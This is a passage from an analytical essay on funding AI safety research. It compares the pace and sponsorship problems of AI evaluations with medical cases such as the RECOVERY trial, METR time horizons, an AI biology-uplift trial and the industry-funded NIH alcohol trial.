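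NVIDIA's pledge points the other way, because it isn't for medicine and, at the exchange rate in CNA's report, is worth about £187 million, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic promised the biosecurity lab. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so it has less to lose than a frontier AI company if research shows that AI agents misbehave. Its pledge and the one to the biosecurity lab both fit the idea that companies give freely when the findings are unlikely to hurt them. But two pledges in one month are too few to tell whether that is the reason, or whether the companies were after publicity or tax benefits, or wanted to please the British government. It would be more telling if OpenAI or Anthropic offered outsiders £100 million in credits to investigate its models and let them publish what they found.

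## COVID-19 research partnerships and the problem of speed

Biomedical partnerships can take decades. GSK scientists began work on the malaria vaccine RTS,S in 1987. From 2001 the Gates Foundation helped pay for it through PATH, a global health non-profit. The final large trial started in 2009 and enrolled about 15,000 infants and young children in seven African countries. Four doses prevented roughly a third of malaria cases among the older children. The European regulator gave a favourable opinion in 2015, but the WHO wanted pilot programmes first, which did not start until 2019. In October 2021, 34 years after the work began, RTS,S became the first malaria vaccine that the WHO recommended for wide use in children.

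Frontier AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, so a partnership this slow would be of little use for studying any of them. But the COVID-19 pandemic showed that medical funders and researchers can sometimes move much faster.

### The Accelerator and RECOVERY

On 10 March 2020 the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the payments company Mastercard launched the COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator to find, test and manufacture treatments. They initially committed up to $125 million, with up to $50 million each from Gates and Wellcome and up to $25 million from Mastercard's charitable fund (Mastercard, 2020). The three funders ran the Accelerator jointly instead of setting up a separate intermediary. They expected that even drugs that already had approval or clinical data would take about a year to reach patients on an accelerated path.

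The three funders made their first grants 20 days later. According to Mastercard's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator Awards $20 Million in Initial Grants* (2020), the British government had by then added £40 million and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, another philanthropy, $25 million. Most of the $20 million went to two trials of whether the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine could prevent COVID-19. Both teams expected results by the end of 2020. The University of Washington's researchers met that date and found that hydroxychloroquine gave no protection. The other team, from an Oxford research unit in Thailand, planned to enrol at least 40,000 people. Although it was funded just as quickly, it enrolled fewer than 5,000 and did not publish its main results until 2024.

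RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for hospital patients, did produce one. Its main grant was £2.1 million from two public funders, UKRI and the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR).

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early February | Public funders call for COVID-19 research proposals |
| 10 March | Oxford researchers draft the protocol, the trial's written plan |
| 19 March | The first patient joins |
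| 14 May | The 10,000th patient joins |
| 5 June | Researchers report that hydroxychloroquine does not help hospital patients |
| 8 June | They stop enrolling patients for dexamethasone, having enough |
| 16 June | They announce that dexamethasone reduces deaths |

Accounts differ on how soon the RECOVERY trial started after it was funded. UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial* says it was running within six weeks of funding, while Daily Excelsior's *The inside story of Recovery* says the first patient enrolled less than two weeks after funders agreed the grant. Both may be right if they count from different dates, since about six weeks passed between the call for proposals and the first patient. Either way, the trial started remarkably fast. Most trials need a year or 18 months to enrol their first patient, according to Richard Haynes, one of the trial's senior researchers, in The Biomedical Scientist's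 *Which drugs work*.

Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) describe the design and final results of the RECOVERY trial. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several existing drugs. All the drugs shared one comparison group, so the trial needed fewer patients and less time. Statisticians often make a shared comparison group √k times the size of each treatment group, where k is the number of treatments. RECOVERY began with four drugs, and its comparison group was twice the size of each drug group.

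Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that suppresses inflammation. Many treatment guidelines at the time advised against steroids for COVID-19, so it was far from obvious that the drug would help. The researchers calculated that about 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 16%. The table shows deaths within 28 days.

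| Breathing support on joining | Dexamethasone | Usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

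A rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths on dexamethasone, adjusted for age. With the same adjustment, the drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 24 on oxygen. It did not help patients who needed no breathing support, and may have harmed them. British doctors adopted the treatment on the day of the announcement. UKRI's *Two years on* gives an estimate of a million lives saved worldwide in the following nine months.

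RECOVERY is better evidence of how fast a trial can run than of how fast many funders can agree. Its main grant came from two public bodies in the same country. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation also contributed core funding, but Horby and colleagues do not list the Accelerator among the funders. The National Health Service (NHS) supplied the dexamethasone, and Roche, AbbVie and Regeneron supplied other drugs.

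### Why RECOVERY was fast

Using death as the endpoint helped a great deal. Patients and staff knew who was getting which drug, which can distort a trial that asks people how they feel, but recording a death doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Deaths also appear in routine health records, so hospitals had little extra to measure. Oxford Population Health, the university department that coordinated the trial, reports that entering a patient took about five minutes, excluding the time needed to obtain consent.

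The researchers used the NIHR's existing hospital network, which already had research nurses in place, and 176 NHS organisations took part. James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* explains that they adapted the protocol of a 1988 trial of heart attack treatments, which had also used simple entry rules and counted deaths. They wrote the new version in two days.

Trials normally wait in a queue for approval from each ethics committee, regulator and hospital. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations declared the trial a priority, and reviewers then decided in hours or days. A member of the trial team said that the reviews were still suitably thorough, and that staff had worked around the clock, which they could not have kept up for long.

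Without these advantages, researchers could not move so quickly even in an emergency. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, researchers planned a trial of several treatments but could not launch it before the outbreak subsided. Stokel-Walker (2021) reports in *On the road to Recovery* that other countries found the British trial hard to copy. Researchers worldwide started thousands of COVID-19 drug trials, yet according to *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*, they found few effective treatments for hospital patients.

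The disease also stayed similar enough for the dexamethasone result to remain useful. American guidelines still recommended steroids for patients on oxygen in 2023, after several new variants of the virus had spread. Other results from the same trial did not last. In June 2021 RECOVERY's researchers reported that Regeneron's antibody treatment saved lives among patients who had not made their own antibodies. The Omicron variant escaped those antibodies, and by January 2022 the US regulator had restricted the treatment so tightly that American doctors could almost never use it. The antibodies attached to a part of the virus that kept changing, whereas dexamethasone acted on the patient's own inflammation. Medical findings can therefore expire within months too, depending on what they are about.

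### How far AI moves during a grant

The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to announce its first awards. RECOVERY's researchers designed their trial and got the dexamethasone result in less than half that time. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Oxford team had one clear question. The UK AI Security Institute had to choose among hundreds of proposals on an open-ended subject, but AI systems kept improving while it did.

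The usual measure of that improvement is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. To calculate it, METR gives an AI model tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

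METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates of January 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The table uses both a round four months and METR's original seven.

| Period | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
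|---|---|---|
| Launch to first awards (about seven months) | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| Six-month grant | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Two-year grant | 64 times | 11 times |
| Launch to the end of a two-year grant | 215 times | 22 times |

By the time a researcher publishes a study designed around the best model of July 2025, newer models could handle tasks dozens or hundreds of times longer. The larger numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because extending the trend far enough gives implausible results. If models start with one-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, then after the 15 years it takes to develop a malaria drug, they would complete tasks that take a person four billion years.

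The measure itself becomes unreliable much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released a week after the Alignment Project's launch, at about two hours and 17 minutes. Sixty-four times that is 146 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR therefore cannot currently check whether a model has reached 146 hours.

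Below 16 hours, the horizon still describes a narrow kind of work. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. The people it times are also new to each task, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task in much less time. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work.

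Old research also doesn't lose value in proportion to the growth in models' horizons. When a new model's horizon is 64 times as long as its predecessor's, a study of the predecessor may have lost all its value or none. Funders need to look at what the study found to judge how much value it has left.

### A trial that new models overtook

Researchers have already run a careful medical-style trial on AI, and newer models have since superseded the ones it tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block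 dangerous biology questions, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the eight weeks from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They worked on five tasks with harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had no teachers and had to work out which supplies they needed. The researchers decided in advance that the main endpoint would be success in all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

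Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

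The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

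Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the laboratory work ended. By then all three companies had newer models. Participants had also gained access to GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the AI group's results combine several generations of models. Many participants struggled with the DNA task because the models gave them wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make far fewer mistakes of that kind, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

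How much this matters depends partly on what the result was. If the mid-2025 models had clearly helped beginners, a reader in 2026 could reasonably assume that better models would help at least as much. The trial found no clear help on the main endpoint, which offers much weaker reassurance about later models. The pattern is roughly reversed for safety methods, because a method that worked on an old model may fail on a stronger one.

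Some of the delay was avoidable. RECOVERY's researchers announced the dexamethasone result eight days after they stopped enrolling patients, published a preliminary report the next month and completed the final version in February 2021. Researchers running a laboratory trial of AI could announce their main result in the same way, though they might need longer for a security review because the findings could help someone misuse biology.

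The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that AI companies set up), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation co-funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, whereas RECOVERY's funders had no part in the decision to publish. Hong and colleagues say that the funders of their trial had no authority over its design or conduct.

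### How much speed is worth

Theoretical work may not need to keep up with new models. The Alignment Project's grantees include mathematicians and economists, and a theorem about incentives will still hold for next year's systems if its assumptions fit them. That condition matters for some of the projects. The UK AI Security Institute says the Stanford work on training methods includes a test of a technical change to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The test result might not apply to models with a different design, even though the general theory could.

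More capable AI can also make theoretical work obsolete by doing it more cheaply, much as better commercial models led ARIA to cancel its machine learning competition. So grants for theory should be longer than grants for experiments on a particular model, but funders should occasionally check that people still need to do the work themselves.

Another objection to hurrying is that quick decisions are often bad, and the pandemic supplies some evidence for this. The Accelerator put most of its first grants into two related drugs that turned out to have little or no value against COVID-19. A quick success can also discourage further research. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that researchers stopped other steroid trials once RECOVERY had published, although six smaller trials had found no effect on deaths. Stopping was defensible,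 since giving patients usual care alone would have been hard to justify, but it left less evidence about who benefits most.

Funders also gain little by rushing their choices. If the Alignment Project had made its awards in six weeks, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Resolution, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.3 during selection instead of 3.4, assuming a four-month doubling time. But it would still grow by a factor of 64 during a two-year grant. Letting researchers change course after the award helps more than cutting months from the review of proposals. RECOVERY's researchers could drop or add a drug without starting a new trial. Under the British government's contract for the Alignment Project, only the department can change a project's scope, so a researcher whose chosen model is out of date must ask permission to study another.

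People also disagree about whether there is an emergency. *METR time horizons now 10x year* infers from the recent growth in time horizons a median of three years until AI matches people across most intellectual work. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and got much later dates. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that few respondents had a firm view. The survey is also three years old, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

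New AI models arrive every few months, whether or not any of them leads to human-level AI, so experiments on a particular model will age fast under almost any of these forecasts. The forecasts matter more for work that takes ten years. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will arrive before a ten-year programme ends and make it worthless. The programme keeps 60% of its expected value, so it is still a better choice than a two-year project that is sure to finish but would be worth half as much as the completed programme.

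### What funders could prepare in advance

AI safety funders can copy much of the preparation that came before the pandemic, but they can't copy RECOVERY's endpoint. No official can order frontier AI companies to give researchers access the way chief medical officers could rally hospitals.

The first step would be a standing network, in which funders pay several university groups and third-party evaluators to keep trained staff, computing power and secure laboratories ready so that work on a new model could start within days. Before COVID-19, British research nurses worked on ordinary trials, which kept their network in practice and justified its cost. An AI network could do the same by routinely testing each major model. The Alignment Project has funded 60 teams, but its grants pay for particular projects rather than for keeping a team ready to study new models.

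Contracts are easier to prepare. British hospitals already use standard agreements for clinical trials, so they don't have to negotiate each one from scratch. The British government's standard terms for the Alignment Project are a start, but the other funders may use different ones. A common contract could also commit AI companies to provide a new model the day it is released and to keep that version available until the study ends. Companies would accept such terms more readily before anyone knew what a particular study would find.

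Reusable protocols have the best record of the three. RECOVERY's design goes back to heart attack research in 1988, and researchers later used it to test at least a dozen COVID-19 treatments. *Empagliflozin in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, which reports one of the later comparisons, lists participating hospitals in six countries outside the UK. METR already works similarly, running much the same tasks on each new model. It needs at least one to two weeks per model, partly because its systems often break down and it has to repeat runs.

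Hong and colleagues have published their analysis code and plan, so another team could repeat their trial with current models. That team could also use a shared comparison group, as RECOVERY did. Testing four models in separate trials of 150 people would take 600 participants. One trial with 75 people for each model and 150 in a shared internet-only group would take 450, and each model would have a larger group to compare with. The team could add a group for each new model as it came out, provided it kept recruiting people to the internet-only group at the same time. Because completion rates in the first trial were low, the new trial would need many more participants or easier tasks.

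## The NIH alcohol trial paid for by drinks companies

AI companies helped pay, through the Frontier Model Forum, for Hong and colleagues' trial of how much the companies' models could help beginners in a laboratory. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial is an unusually well-documented case in medicine of companies paying for a study of their own product. The NIH ended it in June 2018, four months after enrolment began.

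Many earlier studies had found that moderate drinkers have less heart disease than people who never drink. But moderate drinkers may also exercise more or eat better, which could explain the difference. The investigators planned to settle the question by randomly assigning 7,800 people to one drink a day or none. The participants, at 16 sites around the world, would be 50 or older and at high risk of heart disease. The investigators would follow them for an average of six years and compare the two groups' rates of heart attack, stroke, diabetes and death.

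The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the NIH, oversaw the trial. News reports usually put its cost at $100 million, but the sums in MDedge add up to about $88 million. NIAAA was to contribute $20 million over ten years, and private donors were to contribute $67.7 million, or 77% of the total. The donors were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken, Diageo, Pernod Ricard and Carlsberg. They paid through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that raises private money for NIH research. According to DAIC (2018), 105 people had joined when the NIH suspended enrolment on 10 May. NIAAA and the donors had by then spent almost $16 million, or about $150,000 per participant.

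### How the companies came to pay

NIH policy forbids staff to ask companies for donations. The New York Times article *A Study Examines Alcohol’s Benefits. The Industry Is Funding It* used emails and travel records to reveal that NIAAA officials instead arranged for outside scientists to present the trial to drinks executives in 2013 and 2014. Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard and John Krystal of Yale told the executives that a large trial could remove the remaining doubts about moderate drinking. On one slide, they called the trial "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe".

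Lorraine Gunzerath, a retired NIAAA adviser, told the newspaper that approaching the industry had been her idea. She did not believe an institute concerned with preventing alcoholism would ever spend so much of its own money on the possible benefits of drinking. She said the companies would have refused to pay if they had disliked the research team. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and Diageo confirmed that the presentations had influenced their decisions.

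NIAAA was supposed to award the research grant in open competition. *My Primal Scream of Rage*, by the pseudonymous writer Dynomight, uses emails from the official investigation to reconstruct how staff favoured Mukamal. They first advertised a small grant to plan the kind of trial he wanted to run. They asked for an unusually short deadline, which the NIH's central office refused, and one official planned a "vacation" in Boston to discuss the application with him. Mukamal was the only applicant and won the grant. When NIAAA advertised the full trial in 2015, it wrote that it expected applications from scientists who had already completed such a planning grant, and Mukamal won again.

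The companies could also question the design. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018) reports that Mukamal answered their points about methods. In December 2014 they asked whether he would publish negative results. According to Dynomight, he said he would, but added that he expected to find a benefit at least for diabetes. Two months later, he and NIAAA staff worked on an email telling an industry contact that the trial would show that moderate drinking is safe.

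Mukamal told The New York Times that his role had been to educate the executives, not to raise money, and that he had spoken to them long before the NIH announced the grant. He also said he was committed to reporting the data accurately. George Koob, who became NIAAA's director after most of the meetings, said he had not known about them.

Francis Collins, the NIH's director, ordered two reviews after the newspaper's report. A working group of his advisory committee presented its findings on 15 June 2018, and he ended the trial the same day. According to the NIH's later summary (NIH, 2018), the group found that contacts with industry cast doubt on whether NIAAA had planned the trial impartially, and that NIAAA staff had effectively steered the money to one scientist. It also found that the trial might have been too small to detect harm. The other review, by the NIH's Office of Management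 Assessment, found that a few employees had broken the policy on soliciting gifts.

Carome objects that Collins chose the working group's members and appointed his own deputy to lead it. Carome's organisation, Public Citizen, wanted an outside inspector to find out whether anyone in Collins's office had known about the fundraising. The reviews do not answer that question, but their criticisms of NIAAA are credible because the NIH had little reason to exaggerate its own failings.

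### How a design can favour its sponsor

The working group worried that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms", according to Begley and Joseph (2018) in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*. The case against the trial did not involve falsified data.

One reason was the trial's main endpoint, which combined several outcomes into one count but, Healio (2018) reports, left out heart failure. Suppose daily drinking prevented 40 heart attacks but caused 40 cases of heart failure. A trial that counted only the heart attacks would report a benefit, even if all its numbers were correct and the drinkers were no healthier overall.

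A trial also needs many more participants to detect a given percentage change in a rare outcome than in a common one. Suppose that, over six years, 12% of the 3,900 people told not to drink had a heart attack or stroke, and 1.8% developed a particular cancer (both percentages are invented). If drinking cut heart attacks and strokes by a fifth, the trial would have about a 93% chance of detecting the benefit. If drinking raised the cancer rate by a fifth, there would be about 84 cases among drinkers and 70 among non-drinkers. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the trial would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the harm.

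Longer follow-up would help, because cancers caused by alcohol may take decades to develop. If cancer had risen by only 5% by the sixth year, the trial would have had about a 6% chance of detecting the rise, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm.

The investigators also excluded many people whom even light drinking might harm, including those with liver disease, a history of addiction or a family history of breast cancer. Richard Saitz of Boston University told The New York Times that this removed the people most likely to suffer harm, while the public would assume any benefit applied to everyone. The investigators also set the daily dose at only one drink, although many people had long considered two moderate for men.

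All these choices have innocent explanations. It would be wrong to ask somebody with liver disease to drink every day, and a trial long enough to count cancers would have cost much more. The protocol alone doesn't show whether the investigators chose six years to save money or to please the sponsors, so the emails and the response to criticism were important evidence. Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* reports that two NIH staff reviewers had warned that the trial was too small and might be biased. When outside reviewers raised the risk of industry influence, a senior NIAAA official advised Mukamal and his colleagues to ignore them.

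Ending the trial also deprived independent scientists of an answer they wanted. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* describes a later review that reached no conclusions with high certainty. The reviewers thought that level of certainty was unlikely without a randomised trial.

### Why the foundation was not a firewall

Koob had called the foundation an impregnable "firewall" between the companies and the research. The foundation's agreement with NIAAA prohibited the institute from contacting donors to raise money or telling them who would receive the grant. But the executives had met Mukamal and heard his plans before NIAAA asked the foundation for help in early 2015. Scientific American reports that the proposal sent to the foundation did not mention those meetings.

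The foundation received the companies' money and passed it on. It did not choose the question, the design or the investigator, and it relied on NIAAA to disclose earlier contacts. The companies could have obeyed every rule after signing and still have paid for a study whose leader and likely conclusions they had approved of in advance.

The NIH found nothing wrong with the agreement itself and concentrated on what happens before a donation. Officials who want the foundation's help must now fill in a disclosure form describing their earlier contacts with possible donors. The NIH also decided that institutes should discuss planned calls for proposals in open meetings, and that outside scientists should not help write them. It would keep a central record of partnerships refused for reasons such as reputation, so that a company turned away by one institute could not quietly try another. The disclosure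 form still depends on officials answering honestly.

Readers of the trial's official documents could also have missed the companies' role. The foundation's website listed the donors, but the public trial registry named only NIAAA as sponsor, and the title page of the protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (2018), named only NIAAA as funder.

The same foundation has handled company money for less contentious research. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* gives the example of the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, a five-year programme that began in 2014 with $230 million, half of it from drug companies. Those companies wanted to know which biological processes to target with new drugs, so a wrong answer would have cost them money. *Range of Issues Considered at 116th ACD Meeting* (McManus, 2018) reports that Collins defended the NIH's other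 partnerships on diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes. Both programmes used the same intermediary, so the main difference was in what the companies hoped to learn.

### Brain injuries and opioids

The foundation had already had trouble with another donor. In 2012 the National Football League pledged it $30 million for medical research, especially on brain injuries. In 2015 the NIH selected a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University for a study, costing about $16 million, that aimed to detect chronic traumatic encephalopathy in living people. The disease affects the brain and is associated with repeated blows to the head. Stern had publicly opposed the league's proposed legal settlement with former players, and league representatives complained to the NIH that he was biased. The NIH eventually paid for the study with its own money.

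In May 2016, Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice of researchers, and criticised the foundation for failing to act as an effective intermediary. The league denied wrongdoing, and only one party's staff wrote the report. But nobody disputes that the NIH kept the scientist it had chosen and had to find the money elsewhere. The partnership ended in 2017 with about $16 million of the league's pledge unspent.

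Here the officials resisted the sponsor, whereas in the alcohol case they had invited the sponsors' involvement. Their resistance protected the choice of scientist but not the budget, because a donor that learns who has won before it pays can still refuse to fund that team. A coalition funding AI safety research could avoid this by collecting each company's contribution before selection begins.

The NIH took no cash from companies for its opioid research. In 2018 it was planning a partnership with drug companies to develop addiction treatments and safer painkillers, while some opioid manufacturers faced lawsuits over their part in the epidemic. That April an advisory group recommended using only public money, and Collins agreed. Companies could still contribute compounds, data and expertise. The decision was easier because Congress had just greatly increased funding for opioid research, which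 became a $500 million programme.

Letting researchers accept goods but not cash would work less well in AI safety research, because a company can monitor or withdraw access to its model during a study. Researchers might be freer with cash than with model credits if the cash were paid irrevocably in advance and they could spend it on any company's models.

### How much sponsorship changes medical results

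A few troubled cases cannot show how often sponsorship affects research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues collected 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in company-funded studies.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
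|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusions that match the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from inadequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |

If half of independently funded studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-funded studies did. Poor technique does not explain the gap, because the company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to groups or following them up, and were better at concealing who had received which treatment.

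Some of the bias may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as the dose of the rival drug. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them, and trials of the same two drugs sometimes reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid.

Lundh and colleagues could not assign sponsors to studies at random. Companies may prefer to test products that are already likely to succeed, which would give them better results even if the studies were unbiased. The estimate for harms is also very imprecise, with an interval from well below 1 to almost 3. The review therefore provides little evidence about findings of harm, which a brewer or an AI company has most reason to fear.

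Evidence on passive smoking is more alarming. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on its health effects. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The industry may have chosen authors who already held this view, but that would still have tilted the published literature in its favour.

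Chemical companies have behaved similarly. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the epidemiologist David Michaels discussed PFOA, an industrial chemical that DuPont used. In 2002, on the advice of a consultancy that DuPont had hired, West Virginia set the safe level in drinking water at 150 parts per billion, 150 times DuPont's internal limit. Michaels picked his examples to show misconduct, so they can't be used to judge how common it is. Together with the tobacco evidence, though, they suggest that the danger is greater when research could show that a company's main product is harmful than when it could show that one new drug doesn't work.

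### Company money and the content of AI research

A company that pays for a study of its own AI model is more like the brewers than like a drug company in a malaria partnership, because a serious fault in its best model may affect most of what it sells.

The comparison is weaker for the Alignment Project because OpenAI provided about a fifth of that fund, far below the drinks companies' 77%, and much of the money supports general methods and theory. The comparison is closest for evaluations of a named model, such as a test of whether the model helps people make weapons.

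Those evaluations involve many of the same design choices. Suppose a company pays for a study of whether its chatbot makes lonely people worse off. The researchers might reasonably exclude people with a serious mental illness, follow the others for a month and use average loneliness as the endpoint. The study could then miss harm to the most vulnerable users, dependence that takes a year to develop, and a few severe cases that barely change the average.

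Hong and colleagues' biology trial shows how hard it is to judge such a study from its design. It was too small to rule out that the models helped beginners, which suited the companies that had helped pay for it. But the cause was the low completion rate, and there is no sign that the funders asked for a weak design.

#### Measured differences

AI does not appear to have an equivalent of the Cochrane review. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an opinion article comparing AI companies with the tobacco industry, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some time received money from or worked for a big technology company. These figures indicate how many researchers could be open to influence, but not whether the money changed any results. Hiscott acknowledges that the tobacco comparison is limited because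 some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own technology, though she suspects that this may also serve their interests.

Strauss and colleagues offer better evidence because they looked at what companies and universities publish. Their data cover 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers on generative AI, after dividing the credit for joint work. The last column below shows how many papers companies would have published on each topic if the ratio of company to university papers had been the same on every topic.

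| Topic in title or abstract | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |

Companies published much less than their share on misinformation and medicine, but about twice their share on accuracy. They therefore don't avoid every subject that might embarrass them. Customers notice invented facts and faulty code, so companies have a commercial reason to study both. The gap in medicine may exist partly because universities run hospitals. Safety and reliability also made up 16% of company papers, compared with 12% of university papers.

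These counts are small and come from keyword searches. They compare researchers' employers, so they don't measure what happens when a company gives money to a university. They also omit anything a company chose not to publish. Strauss and colleagues report a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published papers between 2023 and 2024 and cite press reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Such reasons would explain the fall without any attempt to hide dangers, but outsiders cannot check what went unpublished.

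In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues measured a more specific advantage on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and companies did not have to publish every score. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would, on average, be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The ranking measured popularity, not safety, but a company could inflate a safety score in the same way by running a test many times and reporting the best result.

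There is also evidence that companies don't suppress all bad news. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised study of 981 people using ChatGPT. People who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. Heavy use may not have caused either, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, but the finding was still unflattering to OpenAI, whose own staff helped to publish it.

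### Companies' own interest in safety

Companies that sell AI models also want them to be safe, because failures lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. This argument applies better to AI companies than to brewers, who cannot remove the alcohol from ordinary beer and still sell the same product. An AI company can retrain a model or add a safeguard, so it may welcome a study that finds a fault it can fix.

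Drug companies have the same interest in safety, but that interest has not always been enough to protect patients. In 2000 a trial funded by Merck found more heart attacks among patients taking its painkiller Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen had probably protected the heart, and continued to sell Vioxx. It withdrew the drug only in 2004, after another of its own trials also found a heart risk, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

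A company's interest in safety is weakest when a finding would delay a release. If waiting would remove a risk, a company concerned only with its finances would wait when

probability of failure × company's own loss > cost of the delay

Suppose a study finds a 2% chance that a new model will cause a disaster costing $10 billion, of which the company would have to pay $1 billion. The company's expected loss is $20 million. If a month's delay would cost it $100 million in profit, it has a financial reason to release the model immediately. But the expected loss to everyone is $200 million, so the public would be better off if the company waited.

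This affects which studies a company will be glad to fund. It might willingly pay for a tool that finds and fixes faults in a few days, or for research on a model already on sale. OpenAI's study with MIT examined a product already in use, so the findings could not delay its launch. A company has much less reason to fund a test that might hold up its next model for six months, and more reason to influence the pass mark, the choice of tester and the date of the report. An outside body therefore needs to make those decisions before the company knows how the model will perform, much as the Health Effects Institute, rather than vehicle makers, selects air pollution studies.

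## The Health Effects Institute and the AI Safety Fund as intermediaries

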